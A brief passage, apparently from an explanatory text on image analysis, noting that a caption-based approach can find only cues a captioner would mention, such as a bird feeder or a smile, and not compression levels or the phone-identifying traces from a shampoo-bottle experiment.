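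It can also find only cues that a captioner mentions. A caption might mention a bird feeder or a smile, but probably not compression levels or the traces that identified the phones in the shampoo-bottle experiment.
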